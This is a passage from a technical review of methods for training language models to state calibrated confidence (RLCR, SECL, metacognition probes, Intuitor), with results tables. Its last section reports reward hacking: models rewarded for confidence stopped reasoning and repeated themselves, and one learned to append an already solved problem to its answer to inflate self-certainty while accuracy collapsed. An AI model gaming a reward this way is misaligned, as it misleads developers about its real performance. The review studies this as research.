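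They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions came without the paragraphs needed to answer them. The comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. The last two columns are averages over six datasets that were not used in training:

| Model and confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
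|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% with ordinary training to 62.1%. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, whereas adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

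The answer-token probability ranked answers best on HotpotQA. Its ECE of 0.36 is close to the model's error rate of 37%, which suggests that the scores were bunched near 1. A calibration map might have corrected that, but none of the baselines included one, so the experiment doesn't show that RLCR beats a calibrated token score on familiar questions. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other datasets, where it ranked answers better, and in a separate experiment on mathematics, where the token probability had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

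An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and the trained model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence stated in the model's reasoning.

### SECL

ConfTuner and RLCR need answers marked right or wrong. SECL replaces the marks with the model's own P(True), and it trains while the model is in use. Hedna and colleagues describe these steps:

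1. The software monitors the entropy of the model's output and starts a burst of 50 training questions when the entropy suggests a new kind of question.
2. The model answers each question and gives its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The software averages over the probabilities of the ten digits, which gives a finer value than the written digit.
3. A frozen copy of the original model computes P(True) for the answer and for several alternatives. Comparing them corrects for the model's tendency to approve any answer it is shown.
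4. If the two scores are more than one bin apart, the software adjusts a small set of added weights to move the stated confidence toward the P(True) score.

SECL takes the difference between the model's stated confidence and the P(True) score, caps it at 15 points, and then halves it. If the model states 90% and the P(True) score is 30%, the target for that question is therefore 82.5%. Using the P(True) score itself as the target raised ECE from 0.052 to 0.085 in one test.

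The test used 2,000 questions from four datasets. "P(True)" here is the score after comparison with alternatives:

| Model | ECE: stated, P(True), SECL | AUROC: stated, P(True), SECL | Brier score, SECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170, 0.065, 0.050 | 0.510, 0.694, 0.587 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225, 0.120, 0.083 | 0.684, 0.718, 0.643 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256, 0.141, 0.056 | 0.558, 0.650, 0.548 | 0.254 |
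| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251, 0.154, 0.110 | 0.600, 0.675, 0.521 | 0.251 |

SECL cut ECE by 56% to 78%, to below that of P(True), the score it learned from. Hedna and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalized beyond its training signal. SECL corrected much of the overconfidence, but it passed on little of P(True)'s information about individual answers. It ranked answers worse than P(True) did in every model, and worse than the untrained stated confidence in three of the four. Two of the trained models had Brier scores slightly worse than 0.25, the score a program would get by stating 50% for every answer.

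### Correctness or the margin as the target

A developer could use the same software to train a model to state its margin. The software would use a calibration map to convert each margin into a training target. SECL comes closest to this because it uses P(True), which is a function of the margin between two tokens.

The choice of target matters most when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model answers with a popular misconception at a margin of 10 nats, which the invented map from earlier converts to 88% confidence. Training toward the margin teaches the model to report 88% whether or not the answer is right. A correctness target penalizes that report because the answer is wrong, so the model can learn to report lower confidence if the training data contain enough similar misconceptions.

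Hedna and colleagues showed that a model trained on a poorly calibrated target closely reproduces the target's miscalibration. They replaced the P(True) score in SECL with agreement among ten sampled answers, which was overconfident, and changed nothing else. ECE for Llama 3.2-3B rose from 0.170 before any training to 0.432. A margin that has saturated after long reasoning would be a similarly bad target.

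Training self-reports to match the margin makes them easier to audit, because anyone with the log-probabilities can check each report against the margin without knowing the right answer. If a model is instead trained to report how likely its answer is to be correct, its reports may differ from the margin for good reason, so a mismatch is not evidence of a fault.

The two targets also need different questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses one prompt to ask the model how certain it is that a sentence is factually correct, and another to ask how "internally certain" it is, whether or not the sentence is true. A user who sees "88%" will almost always read it as an answer to the first question.

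### What models learn when trained on their own accuracy

Training a model to predict its own correctness may still produce something close to a report of the margin. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

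For each question, the researchers computed two quantities from the probabilities of the option letters. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. The two can be far apart. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. The margin is 4.6 nats, so it would also suggest a confident answer.

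Yax and colleagues read the predicted accuracy from a linear probe on the last layer instead of training the models to write a number. They trained the probe together with a small set of added weights to minimize the squared error against accuracy. Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on the test topics. Part of that gain may come from switching from written numbers to a probe.

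For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Predictions were high for many questions on which the model firmly preferred a wrong option, and none fell below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions were easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications and easy additions. Philosophy is much further from the subjects in its training set. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on academic or medical questions, their predictions tracked consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions moved from accuracy toward consistency as the questions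 became less similar to the training data (correlation 0.49).

The predictions also tracked consistency first, doing so early in training on both the training and test topics. On the academic and medical questions, the models later learned their accuracy on the training questions, but this did not carry over to the test topics.

The output layer encodes the option probabilities almost directly, so the probe might have been reading them there. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe at the middle of the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the special accuracy tracking on arithmetic mostly disappeared, but the predictions still tracked consistency.

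Their explanation is that a model has two sources of information. It can read how concentrated its own preferences are, which works for any question. It can also learn from experience which kinds of question it gets right, as an outside observer could. The second source can reveal a confident mistake, but only on kinds of question the model has experience with.

This limits what to expect from ConfTuner and RLCR on new topics, although the experiment tested neither. If the pattern holds for written confidence, the number a trained model gives for an unfamiliar question will contain much the same information as the entropy or margin of the option-letter probabilities, which software can compute directly when log-probabilities are available. The evidence comes from small models answering without reasoning. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so a working system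 would need to keep the original weights.

### Rewarding confidence itself

Other work rewards the model for being confident, whether or not its answers are right. The aim is usually to improve reasoning without labeled answers, but the training directly changes the signal that a self-report would use.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty measures how far each token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the response. Apart from a constant, this is DeepConf's token score computed over the whole vocabulary. The model generates seven responses to a problem, and GRPO makes the more self-certain ones more likely.

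Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with Intuitor raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the reward was based on correct answers. Self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better in the Intuitor model than in the one rewarded for correctness. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that accuracy rose with confidence.

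Later studies trained in other settings and found that the gains don't last. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four confidence rewards on programming problems, including the probability gap averaged over all tokens. Two of the researchers had also worked on Intuitor. They started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared the results with rewards for passing tests:

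| | Confidence rewards | Reward for passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new programming problems | Best result 16.6% at step 30; down to 9.3% by step 200 with self-certainty | 15.4% at step 100 |
| Average response length at step 100 | 731 to 1,049 tokens, from about 7,300 | About 5,300 tokens |

Short responses earned higher confidence scores, so training led the models to stop reasoning at length and start repeating themselves. Of the four rewards, the probability gap led to the worst repetition when Jin and colleagues trained directly on the test problems.

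Confidence also became less informative. At step 105, scores had risen for both right and wrong programs, and all four measures separated the two less well than in the model rewarded for passing tests. A model can raise a confidence reward by sharpening every distribution, much as a lower temperature would, without learning anything about which answers are right.

Other work reports similar collapses. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that rewarding self-certainty alone led to fixed templates of about 100 tokens. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), two small models' accuracy on mathematics fell to zero while their self-certainty kept rising. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, concludes that these rewards depend on an existing link between confidence and correctness, which optimization can weaken.

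Differences in the starting model and the length of training may explain why the results conflict on whether confidence still tracks correctness. Intuitor started with base models that could improve a lot by learning to write orderly solutions, and it penalized moving too far from the original model. Jin and colleagues started with a model that already reasoned at length, and their main runs had no such penalty. Even Intuitor failed when a fixed copy of the original model supplied the scores. After about 100 steps, the model learned to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its self-certainty while accuracy collapsed.

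SECL also takes its scores from a fixed copy, but its loss applies only to the stated confidence, so padding the answer brings no benefit. A developer who rewards confidence in the answer itself should expect the old calibration map to fail and measure the ranking again before using the margin in a self-report.
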